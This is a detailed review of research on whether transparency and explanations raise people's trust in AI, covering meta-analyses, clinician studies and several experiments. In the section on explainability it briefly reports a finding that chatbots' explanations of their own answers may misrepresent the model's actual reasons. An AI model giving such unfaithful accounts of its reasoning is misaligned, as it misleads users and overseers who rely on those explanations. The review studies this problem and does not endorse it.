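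There are good reasons to expect surveys to find a stronger link between transparency and trust than experiments do. In a survey, a generally favourable opinion of a system can raise the ratings of both. Correcting for unreliable measurement also adds more to a correlation between two questionnaires than to the result of an experiment. The other rows fit this explanation, and the difference between designs was statistically significant for interaction quality and experience with AI.

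Because most of the studies are experiments, Yu's average for transparency is better evidence of cause and effect than most averages in this literature. But a study can count as experimental even if the researchers did not manipulate the factor being related to trust. Nineteen of the studies that relate trust to experience with AI count as experimental, although researchers cannot randomly assign past experience. They must have run an experiment on something else and also asked participants about their experience. Some of the 61 effects for transparency may likewise be correlations between two ratings that participants gave during an experiment. If so, an estimate based only on effects where researchers manipulated transparency could be lower than .25.

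### Transparency compared with other factors

Yu ranks the factors by their corrected correlations and suggests that designers and policymakers prioritize the stronger ones, such as information quality, social influence and attitude toward technology. Transparency ranks slightly above the AI's performance and well below the top factors.

| Factor | Effects | r | ρ | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
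|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward technology | 8 | .58 | .65 | .37 to .93 | .18 to 1.11 |
| Social influence | 9 | .50 | .57 | .49 to .65 | .44 to .71 |
| Information quality | 23 | .32 | .37 | .26 to .48 | .04 to .70 |
| Anthropomorphism | 27 | .29 | .32 | .22 to .42 | .00 to .64 |
| Interaction quality | 11 | .29 | .31 | .10 to .53 | −.11 to .74 |
| Transparency | 66 | .25 | .26 | .21 to .31 | .01 to .51 |
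| AI performance | 68 | .23 | .24 | .18 to .30 | −.09 to .56 |

The comparison with performance shows how misleading such a ranking can be. Transparency (.26) and performance (.24) are almost level overall, but transparency is ahead by .11 within correlational studies and by .10 within experimental studies. The overall gap is smaller largely because over half of the performance studies are correlational, and those tend to give higher numbers, while almost all the transparency studies are experimental.

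It would be just as wrong to conclude that transparency matters more than performance, because experimental effects depend on how strong a contrast the researchers set up. A correlation does not show whether going from no explanation to a full one is a larger or smaller step than, for example, going from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. The average for performance is also less reliable than the one for transparency, because smaller studies reported larger effects of performance (Egger's test, p = .004). Yu's formal test of design also showed no significant difference for performance, although the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

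Social influence is by definition a person's own impression of what others think, and someone who trusts an AI may be more inclined to believe that friends and colleagues approve of it. Its average comes from nine studies, while the average for transparency comes from 66 effects. Even if social influence causes trust, it may be of little use for calibrating it, because colleagues can approve of a poor system as strongly as a good one.

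Attitude toward technology is close in meaning to trust. People who like new technology tend to agree with favourable statements about an AI, so a high correlation between the two is unsurprising. Designers can make little use of this correlation because the attitude is a characteristic of the user.

Information quality overlaps with transparency. In the meta-analysis, it covers how rich, precise and personalized the AI's information is, and it averages .37 as a separate category. Later in the thesis, Yu treats accuracy and personalization as parts of transparency. Combining the two categories would give an average, weighted by participants, of about .29. Some of the apparent advantage of information quality over transparency therefore depends on how the analyst separates them.

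These averages also come from different studies, with different people and systems, and each describes one factor. To compare the importance of transparency and accuracy properly, a researcher would have to vary both over realistic ranges in the same experiment and measure how much each changes trust.

### Chatbots, generative AI and acceptance

Yu finished collecting data before research on generative AI became common, and suggests that people may judge generative AI by different factors. Many of the transparency studies concern tools that support decisions, recommend products or suggest diagnoses. A short reason for one recommendation may affect trust differently from a chatbot's long, fluent answers.

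More recent syntheses cover chatbots but do not always include transparency. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, pooled 65 articles on conversational AI assistants, with 106 effect sizes and 44,803 participants. They searched in July 2024 for terms including "chatbot", "voice assistant" and "generative AI". They chose seven factors based on theory and how often earlier researchers had studied them, and transparency was not one of them.

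Trust correlated most strongly with social influence (.445), social presence (the sense of dealing with a social being; .440), the product's performance (.430) and its perceived usefulness (.421). The correlations with ease of use (.315) and anthropomorphism (.281) were weaker, and the correlation with perceived risk was negative (−.344). Researchers choose factors partly based on the theories they start from. For example, the technology acceptance model explains people's use of a technology by how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Researchers who start from that model ask about those two factors and may never ask whether the system's reasons are apparent.

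The figure of .430 for performance is far above the .15 that Yu found in experimental studies. Most of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' synthesis used experiments or structural equation modelling, which fits a network of relationships to data, often survey answers. Where a study gave no correlation, Zhang and colleagues could estimate one from a regression coefficient, β, using the formula r = .98β + .05 for positive values. But β is adjusted for the other predictors in the model, so its size depends on which ones the researchers included. The gap between the two syntheses may therefore be due more to their methods than to differences in how people respond to AI.

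Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, included transparency but measured acceptance rather than trust. They pooled 287 effect sizes from 61 publications, representing more than 119,000 people, and examined eight features that designers can change: transparency, capability, reliability, anthropomorphism, breadth of expertise, human involvement, the AI's role and its cost. The abstract lists capability, role, expertise and anthropomorphism as significant influences, but not transparency.

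This is compatible with the positive association with trust. Li and colleagues define acceptance as a favourable response to AI as a substitute for a person, which can include feeling comfortable relying on it as well as deciding to use it. Someone might trust a diagnostic system more after an explanation but still prefer a doctor. People may also accept an opaque system because it is cheap or convenient. Overall, Li and colleagues found a small but decreasing reluctance to accept AI.

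Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled trust as a link between people's beliefs about an AI and their intention to use it. They combined 40 studies using meta-analytic structural equation modelling, which fits one model to pooled correlations among several variables. Perceived usefulness and expected performance influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes. The method could in principle estimate the effect of transparency with performance held constant, which is not possible when each factor's effect is averaged separately. It would not establish causation, however, if the underlying data came from surveys.

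Two reviews describe trust in AI without reducing it to an average. Banczyk and Dibbern (2026), in *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, reviewed 57 studies to build a framework of what trust rests on and what precedes it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that trust in AI "is not one thing" and varies with the system, the person and the context. Yu's results vary widely, which fits that view, but the variation does not show which differences matter for transparency. Yu lists no meaningful difference for transparency between robots, virtual agents and embedded algorithms, or between online and offline studies. Study design also explains little of the spread, since the true correlations have a standard deviation of .19 among the 61 experimental effects and .20 among all 66.

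## Syntheses that ask only about explanations and trust

Yu's average covers many forms of transparency, from confidence displays to lessons on machine learning, so a designer deciding whether to explain an AI's outputs needs a narrower estimate. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of explainability and found a weak positive correlation with trust. Their average is precise, but they do not make clear what those studies measured. Reviews that count the results of studies with clinicians have a similar problem.

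### How Atf and Lewis chose their studies

Atf and Lewis searched three databases (Scopus, IEEE and Web of Science) for work published from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in its title, abstract or keywords. They found 1,305 records and kept 90. They discarded studies that used incorrect statistical methods or left out basic statistics, such as the sample size, the reliability of the questionnaire or a correlation coefficient.

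The 1,305 records are the combined total from the three databases. Many articles appear in more than one database, so the number of distinct articles was probably lower. Atf and Lewis do not report how many duplicates they removed. Any article that entered the analysis twice would make the confidence interval too narrow.

The search would also have missed any psychologist's experiment on "explanations" whose abstract never used the word "explainability", and the published search terms limit the results to computer science.

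Atf and Lewis focus on non-generative AI. The most common systems in the 90 studies were deep neural networks (25 studies), decision trees (20) and support vector machines (15). In 30 studies, the explanations came from methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Another 25 studies used models simple enough for a person to follow directly. A chatbot's explanation of its own answer is different because it is generated in the same way as the answer. Atf and Lewis cite Turpin's finding that such explanations may misrepresent the model's actual reasons. Their average is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot's explanations.

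### The average and the range around it

The random-effects average correlation between explainability and trust is r = .196 (95 per cent confidence interval .174 to .218), so explainability is associated with a little under 4 per cent of the variation in trust. The fixed-effect average is .204 (.194 to .214). The width of that interval implies about 35,500 participants in total, or nearly 400 per study.

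A random-effects analysis gives small studies more weight than a fixed-effect analysis does. If small studies had reported much larger correlations than big ones, the random-effects average would be higher than the fixed-effect average, but it is slightly lower. Atf and Lewis also found a symmetrical funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision, though they judged the symmetry by eye and report no formal test. Together, these checks give little sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Atf and Lewis add that most studies fall inside the funnel's boundaries, but that reflects how closely the studies agree and has little to do with whether any are missing.

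The I² is 78 per cent, partly because the studies are large. With 100 participants per study, the same variation in true correlations would give an I² of about 47 per cent.

The variance of the true correlations, τ², is .009. Atf and Lewis do not report a prediction interval, but their figures are enough to calculate one. Software for pooling correlations usually works on the Fisher z scale, where the precision of a correlation depends only on the number of participants. The conversion is

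z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

so r = .196 becomes z = .1986. Dividing this by the reported test statistic, 17.126, gives a standard error of .0116. With 90 studies, the multiplier t is about 1.99, and the interval is

.1986 ± 1.99 × √(.009 + .0116²) = .1986 ± .190

which runs from .008 to .389. Converted back to correlations, the range is about .01 to .37. If τ² were on the scale of r itself, the upper end would be .39 and the lower end would still be .01.

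The confidence interval, .174 to .218, contains only about one in five of the true correlations. If the true correlations follow a normal curve, about 2% are below zero, compared with about 10% for Yu's wider set of transparency studies.

If these correlations were effects of adding an explanation, the average would correspond to d = .40, meaning that a random person who saw the explanation would trust the system more than a random person who did not about 61 times in 100. For a new system, the figure could be anywhere from 51 to 71, where 50 would mean no difference. A designer could be fairly confident that an explanation would not lower trust on average, but would have to test the system to find out whether the explanation made a noticeable difference.

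Much of this research did not originally aim to raise trust. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its aim, as quoted by Atf and Lewis, was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A correlation between explainability and trust cannot show whether explanations lead to appropriate trust, because it would be positive whether they raised trust in good systems or in bad ones.

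### Inconsistencies in the paper

Atf and Lewis call the same correlation "moderate" in the abstract and weak in the results, where they use a scale on which correlations from .1 to .3 are weak and those from .3 to .5 are moderate. A few lines later they call it moderate again. The wording in the abstract could mislead people who read nothing else. The scale's minimum for a moderate correlation, .3, is equivalent to d = .63.

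They also give two versions of the main result:

| | r | 95% confidence interval | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of results | .196 | .174 to .218 | 17.126 |
| Text | .194 | .174 to .210 | 7.68 |

Z is the average correlation on the Fisher scale divided by its standard error, so the correlation, interval and Z in each row should agree. The figures in the table agree with each other and with the reported I² and τ², so they all probably came from one analysis. The figures in the text do not agree, because a correlation of .194 with Z = 7.68 would have an interval of about .15 to .24, and an interval of .174 to .210 would need a Z of about 20.

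The text may contain typos or figures from an earlier version of the analysis. Either way, the correlation is about .2 and clearly above zero. Even with the larger standard error implied by Z = 7.68, the prediction interval would run from about .00 to .37, because nearly all of its width comes from differences between studies. The discrepancy is a reason to use the table and to be a little less confident in the parts of the analysis that readers cannot check.

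It is unclear how some of the studies measured trust. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistics, but they describe only 60 of the 90 studies as using questionnaires, and the other 30 as using qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. These statements could both be true, since researchers who interview people may also report statistics. But a correlation requires a number for each participant's trust, and Atf and Lewis do not explain how an interview provided one.

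Some qualitative findings are useful evidence about where trust comes from but provide no correlation to pool. In their background section, Atf and Lewis describe work by Cech and Wagner with residents of a district of Vienna, who helped to design a tool showing each person's carbon footprint. The residents trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had built it rather than a company. They valued detailed explanations of the calculation, but these made little difference to their experience.

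At least some of the 30 studies probably contributed to the calculation. In a random-effects analysis, no study can have a weight greater than 1/τ², which is about 111 here, however many participants it has. A standard error of .0116 requires a total weight of 1/.0116², or about 7,400, and therefore at least 67 correlations. The other studies could reach that number only if some of them supplied more than one correlation.

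Leaving out the 30 studies would barely affect the precision of the average. With 60 similar studies, the confidence interval would be about .17 to .22. The average itself could change more. If the 30 had an average correlation of .30, the remaining 60 would average .14. Atf and Lewis do not report separate averages, so readers cannot tell whether the two groups differ.

### Explanations given and explanations perceived

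The largest uncertainty is what "explainability" refers to in each study. Researchers may have given an explanation to one group and withheld it from another in some studies, and in others they may have had everyone use the same system and rate how explainable it seemed. Atf and Lewis call explainability the independent variable and trust the dependent variable, but they do not say in which studies the researchers manipulated explainability.

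The synthesis sorts all 90 studies by how the system presented its explanations. It used interactive dashboards in 40 studies, written explanations in 25, charts and other visualizations in 20, and explanations at several levels of detail in 5. This suggests that participants usually saw a real explanation. But if every participant in a study saw the same one, only their ratings of it could correlate with trust.

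The selection criteria suggest that many of the studies were surveys. Atf and Lewis looked for composite reliability, among other statistics. It measures how consistently a set of questionnaire items reflects one concept and is most common in survey research. Experimenters usually report the difference between two groups, and Atf and Lewis do not mention converting these differences into correlations.

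The pooled r = .196 can be read as the effect of adding an explanation only if it comes from experiments. If half of the 90 studies correlated two ratings and averaged r = .26, while the other half were experiments and averaged .13, the overall average would still be about .20. But the effect of adding an explanation would be d = .26, not the .40 that r = .196 implies. The gap between the halves would account for just under half of the reported τ², and it could reach about .19 before it exceeded all the variation that Atf and Lewis report.

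There is some reason to expect a gap in this direction. Yu found one for transparency, although it was not statistically significant. Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. Among findings that one thing affects another, the effect of transparency on trust was the most common, with 121 findings from 116 papers. The results differed by method:

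| Method | Findings | Trust increased | No effect | Trust decreased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observation | 103 | 94 (91%) | 2 | 7 |
| Controlled experiment | 14 | 8 (57%) | 6 | 0 |

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that these are counts of extracted findings, not a pooled effect. There are also only fourteen experimental findings, and a small experiment can easily miss an effect that a large survey would detect. Still, the counts suggest that the evidence looks more favourable when researchers observe transparency than when they manipulate it.

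One study can provide both an effect of explanations on trust and a correlation between understanding and trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants viewed visualizations explaining an AI's decisions, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. They rated their trust in the AI and their understanding of it under both conditions. The text raised trust by .255 on average, and each one-unit change in a participant's understanding between conditions was associated with a .682 change in trust. This association was 13 times its standard error, while the part of the text's effect that the analysis attributed to understanding was about 3.5 times its standard error. A meta-analyst who recorded the association between the changes would therefore get a larger correlation than one who recorded the effect of the text.

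The analysis attributed nearly all of the text's effect on trust (.239 of .255) to perceived understanding. That is a plausible account of why explanations raise trust, but the researchers assigned only the text, not the participants' sense of understanding. Something else, such as a liking for fluent prose, may have raised both ratings. Participants saw a visualization in both conditions, so the result applies to adding text to an existing explanation.

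Atf and Lewis are also unclear about what they mean by trust. They say they are interested in confidence and predictability, but in their discussion they describe trust both as a belief about a system and as a decision to rely on it. They also distinguish enforcing trust from empowering people to decide for themselves, but include both in a single average.

### Studies of clinicians

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies in which practising clinicians used or judged AI with explanations. They searched two databases in March 2023, screened 778 articles and kept ten. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could either raise or lower it.

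| Subject of the study | Clinicians | How researchers assessed trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' intention to use AI | 295 | Questionnaire | Increase |
| Radiographic images | 86 | Questionnaire | Increase |
| Digital pathology | 31 | Questionnaire and interviews | Increase |
| Brain tumour scans | 10 | Questionnaire | Increase |
| Antibiotic resistance | Not stated | Clinicians' own accounts | Increase |
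| X-rays | 223 | Questionnaire | No effect |
| Knee images | 13 | Confidence score | No effect |
| Breast cancer prediction | 2 | Impression and confidence | No effect |
| Chemotherapy | 41 | Questionnaire and interviews | Varied |
| Cancer prescriptions | 24 | Interviews | Varied |

The count of three studies with no effect is too high. In their discussion, Rosenbacke and colleagues count only two and call the third, a breast cancer study by Kaur and colleagues, inconclusive. That study mainly developed a way of scoring trust and tried it with two physicians. In the knee study, Cabitza and colleagues used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust and found that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. As the review describes it, the knee study did not compare AI with and without explanations, so it provides little evidence about whether explanations matter.

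Some of the increases are equally weak evidence. The largest study to report one, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in three hospitals in Taiwan. Physicians who found AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use AI, but this only relates one perception to another. In the pathology study, by Evans and colleagues, 70 per cent of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10 per cent disagreed, but people may not be good judges of what changed their attitude. By contrast, the largest study to report little or no effect on trust, by Gaube and colleagues, showed 223 physicians X-rays with and without annotations that served as explanations.

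Rosenbacke and colleagues also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely flaws in its design or conduct were to distort the result. They rated all ten as moderate or moderate to high, so there are no low-risk studies to check the others against.

The two studies with varied results, both by Naiseh and colleagues, help show why an explanation might fail. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. An average across clinicians would combine their results with those of clinicians who read the explanations carefully.

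### What a count of results can show

Counting results has some uses. If the studies by Naiseh and colleagues are sound, they refute the idea that explanations always raise clinicians' trust. A count also shows where studies disagree and can include interviews, which are hard to fit into a meta-analysis of correlations.

Counting significant and null results does not show how large an effect is, and it gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295. It is also a poor guide to whether effects differ between studies. Suppose that explanations raised trust by exactly d = .40 in every hospital, and ten teams each ran an experiment with two groups of 50 clinicians. The standard error of each result would be about .20, so a team would need to observe a difference of at least .39 to reach statistical significance, and about half would. The count would be about five increases and five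 null results, although explanations worked equally well everywhere. Running more experiments of the same size would not change the proportion.

The same count could also arise if explanations had a large effect in half of the hospitals and none in the rest. A reviewer needs the size and precision of each result to tell these possibilities apart.

### A larger review of medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They judged the studies too different in design, explanations and measures for a meta-analysis, so they counted results instead. Of the 33 studies that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 (73 per cent) reported a positive effect, seven had mixed results,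 one found no effect, and one found a decrease.

That looks much more favourable than five out of ten, but the studies are weak. Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 moderate and 8 low (these add up to 52, so one study may appear twice). They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. More importantly, 20 studies had no comparison condition. If clinicians see only a system with explanations and say that they trust it, they may have trusted it just as much without the explanations.

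The studies with a low risk of bias give less support to the idea that explanations raise trust. In one survey, 97 clinicians gave high trust ratings to AI with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced its output, but the survey could not show what caused the ratings. Another study randomly assigned 118 participants to one of three types of explanation. Trust was highest with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Every group received an explanation, however, so the study did not test whether having one raises trust. In a third study, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer results, and the extra detail did not affect their trust.

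Ud Din and colleagues also found signs that the type of explanation matters. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists reported low trust in an AI whose heatmaps often highlighted the wrong places. In another, seven radiologists doing a similar task received explanations based on medical concepts, and their trust improved. Both groups were very small, and other differences between the studies could explain the results. Radiologists also have good reason to trust an AI less when it highlights the wrong part of an image, so lower trust does not necessarily mean the explanation failed.

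Weak studies may also exaggerate the benefits. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies of performance rather than trust and found larger effects in studies with a higher risk of bias. If the same is true of trust, the 73 per cent figure is too high.

The quality of the AI may explain some of the remaining variation. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review of explanations and other factors, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones.

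## Experiments in which transparency raised, lowered or did not change trust

Transparency can raise trust in one experiment and lower it in another because experiments differ in what researchers reveal, how good the system is, and what participants expect. Meta-analyses average across these factors, but a few of the experiments they include vary two of them at once, which can show when the effect changes direction.

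### When the result disappoints

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three messages. The first gave only the final grade. The second also explained that a statistical procedure had corrected for the graders' bias and accuracy. The third added the raw grades from each peer and how the algorithm had changed them.

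Learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Learners had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec treated them as disappointed if the grade they gave themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

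| Message | Trust among disappointed learners | Trust among other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all learners, the message made no significant difference to trust (p = .42), so a meta-analyst who recorded only the overall result would enter an effect near zero. But the effect depended on whether learners were disappointed with their grade (p = .035). Among those who were, an explanation of the grading procedure was associated with higher trust, but also showing them the raw grades more than cancelled the gain. Kizilcec had seen something similar in a university class, where students who complained about a harsh grader calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, then became upset again when they saw the original and adjusted grades.

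Kizilcec concludes that transparency did not affect learners who got the grade they expected. Yet trust among these learners was .48 lower with an explanation of the procedure than without one. Relative to the spread of scores, this drop is almost as large as the .70 gain among disappointed learners. Each of the six groups probably had only 15 to 20 people, so neither change is reliable on its own. If the drop is real, it may be because the explanation mentioned biased graders, a problem satisfied learners had no reason to think about before.

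A more recent experiment also links trust to expectations. For *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an AI's suitability scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. After each applicant, participants rated their trust in the algorithm and said whether it had given the score they expected. Trust was .44 higher on a 5-point scale when the scores were accurate, and in the analysis, expectations accounted for the whole difference. But participants answered both questions at the same time, so distrust may also have made scores seem unexpected.

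Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected each score. The charts for the inaccurate scores were wrong in the same direction as the scores. One chart showed English skills lowering the score of an applicant whose CV said they were fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues expected the charts to make such errors more noticeable, but the charts did not. People who saw charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a 5-point scale) and stayed closer to the wrong scores.

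### Real and empty explanations

An explanation may raise trust simply because it is there. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60 per cent agreed if they heard no reason, 94 per cent if they heard a real one, and 93 per cent if the person asking said only that they had to make copies.

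Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how explanations affect trust in a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" ones, which stated, for example, that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The other ten were told how the app used her details and how certain each recommendation was.

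| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average answer to that question (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, an empty explanation raised trust about three-quarters as much as a real one. It also left people feeling that they understood the algorithm, although it told them nothing about how the algorithm worked. With ten people in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether real explanations are better than empty ones, and the paper reports no significance tests.

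The empty explanations also included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. Some of the added trust may be a response to that claim rather than to the form of an explanation.

Poor explanations can also make people think less of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had participants use an image classifier that explained its individual decisions. Participants underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader. An empty sentence about calories may have raised trust because it is hard to check, whereas anyone can see when a classifier has highlighted the wrong part of a picture.

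Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any output, which makes it more important to know whether an explanation raises trust through its content or only through its fluency. The added text that raised trust in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* may have done so either way. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, which would separate the two effects. The same comparison would be useful for cited sources and visible reasoning, since a list of links might raise trust even if nobody opens them.

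### Faithful explanations and accurate models

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the quality of the system and the explanation it gave. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labelled them again with the help of a classifier that was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. For each classifier, one group saw only its labels. A second group also saw the four words that had most influenced each label, highlighted in colour, and a third saw the labels with four random words highlighted in the same way.

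The researchers checked that the faithful highlights reflected how the classifiers labelled tweets. Given only the four highlighted words, each classifier produced the same label as for the full tweet at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 77 per cent for four random words.

The 286 participants with valid data, about 32 in each of the nine groups, filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire and rated how well they understood the system.

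| Classifier's accuracy | Trust: no highlights | Trust: faithful | Trust: random | Understanding: no highlights | Understanding: faithful | Understanding: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Classifier accuracy affected trust most, and highlights never raised it. With the best classifier, even faithful highlights lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected humanlike reasons but saw words that happened to be statistically useful. With the 76 per cent classifier, faithful highlights made no difference and random ones reduced trust. Participants gave the worst classifier low ratings whatever it displayed. What participants did with the labels sometimes differed from their questionnaire answers.

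Average trust and average felt understanding were very strongly correlated across the nine groups (r = .97). Group averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, but a survey of these participants would probably still have found that people who felt they understood the system trusted it more. That finding would not show that explanations raise trust, because adding highlights in this experiment usually left people feeling that they understood the system less.

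How predictable participants found a classifier also depended on its accuracy. The classifier with 3 per cent accuracy nearly always gave the opposite label to the one with 97 per cent accuracy, so anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. Participants still rated the less accurate classifier much less predictable.

Researchers can also make a model more transparent by disclosing its accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomized experiments in which people's trust depended on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A study that discloses high accuracy may therefore find a different effect from one that discloses low accuracy, even though a meta-analyst could code both as "accuracy disclosed".

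### A warning before a malfunction

Telling people about a system's weakness need not reduce their trust, and it may protect trust later. In a driving simulator in Germany, 47 people rode in an automated car on a motorway. Researchers had told about half of them that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then stop at the side of the road. These participants also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

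Before the main drive, trust on a 7-point scale averaged 5.19 among those who had received the warning and 5.33 among the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Halfway through the drive, 12 people with the warning and 11 without it experienced a malfunction.

| | Just before the malfunction | Just after | After one more overtaking manoeuvre | End of the drive |
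|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Without warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |

Trust dropped by .47 and then recovered in the group that received no warning, but hardly changed in the group that received one. The researchers tested each group separately and found a significant dip only in the group without a warning, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the two dips differed. The warning also came with a practice malfunction, so that experience may have helped as much as the information did.

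The result that enters a meta-analysis depends on when researchers measure trust. Just after the malfunction, the group with the warning scored .54 points higher on trust, but over half of that difference existed before the drive began. At the end, the groups trusted the car equally. Measuring trust only at the end would have shown no effect, and without a malfunction there would have been no drop in trust for the warning to prevent.

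### Four kinds of transparency in career advice

Yu followed the meta-analysis with two experiments of the same design, each testing two aspects of transparency. Participants answered 60 questions about their interests, and an AI "career advisor" gave them a report that listed their scores on six types of interest and recommended four jobs. They then rated the advisor's trustworthiness in terms of its ability, benevolence (whether it acts for their benefit) and integrity.

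The first experiment had 315 students at an Asian university. Yu varied disclosure by giving some of them an extra page on how the advisor had chosen the jobs. Yu also varied accuracy, secretly swapping some students' two highest scores with their two lowest, so that a sociable student with no taste for manual work might be advised to become an automotive engineer.

The second experiment had 168 business students from an online recruitment platform. The advisor described its method in either everyday language or technical jargon, and described its recommendations as either tailored to the individual or common to most people.

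The table shows how much each change affected ratings on 7-point scales. The second column gives participants' ratings of the aspect that Yu varied, with the more transparent version first.

| Aspect | Did participants notice? | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Barely (4.77 against 4.50) | .10 | .00 | .10 |
| Accuracy | Yes (4.77 against 3.66) | .57 | .29 | .48 |
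| Clarity | No (6.01 against 6.08) | .10 | .05 | .10 |
| Personalization | Barely (5.64 against 5.35) | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Only accuracy had clear effects, on perceived ability and integrity. By raising perceived ability, it also raised trust by about .41. Most researchers would call accuracy a matter of performance, because a report that reverses someone's interests is a faulty product, though Yu counts it as part of transparency. If accuracy is treated as performance, the result agrees with what Papenmeier and colleagues found for classifiers.

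The null result for disclosure is fairly informative. The 95 per cent confidence interval for perceived ability runs from about −.14 to .30 standard deviations, which excludes an effect of about .5. An effect of that size would be equivalent to the average correlation between transparency and trust in Yu's meta-analysis, although perceived ability is only one part of trustworthiness and the average is for trust. Participants spent an average of more than a minute on the extra page, so most probably did not skip it. Yu points out that everyone also read descriptions of the interest types and jobs, which may have made the extra page stand out less.

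In an unplanned analysis, disclosure raised perceived ability among men and slightly lowered it among women. Yu tested several such differences without predicting their direction, so this one may be due to chance.

The null results for clarity and personalization are much weaker evidence, because participants hardly noticed the changes. They found the jargon as clear as the everyday language, perhaps because many of them used AI often. Participants who rated the advice as clearer also rated the advisor as more able (r = .59), and the correlation between rated personalization and perceived ability was .67. But the wording that Yu assigned to these same participants had an effect on perceived ability equivalent to a correlation of only about .04.

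### Why trust might rise or fall

In an online experiment with 199 people, explanations that showed the inner workings of an algorithm for university admissions, or let people interact with it, improved their comprehension but did not affect their trust. This is evidence against the way designers usually hope transparency works, which is that people learn how a system reaches its outputs, see that the method is sound and trust it more. If transparency worked that way, trust should rise only when people have learned something, and real explanations should raise it more than empty ones. The nutrition app provides weaker evidence against this account, since people who had learned nothing about its algorithm still trusted it more.

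These results do not rule out a weaker version of the idea, that understanding a system makes trust more appropriate without raising it on average. To refute that version, researchers would have to vary the quality of the system, test what people learned, and find that those who learned most were no better at telling the good system from the bad one.

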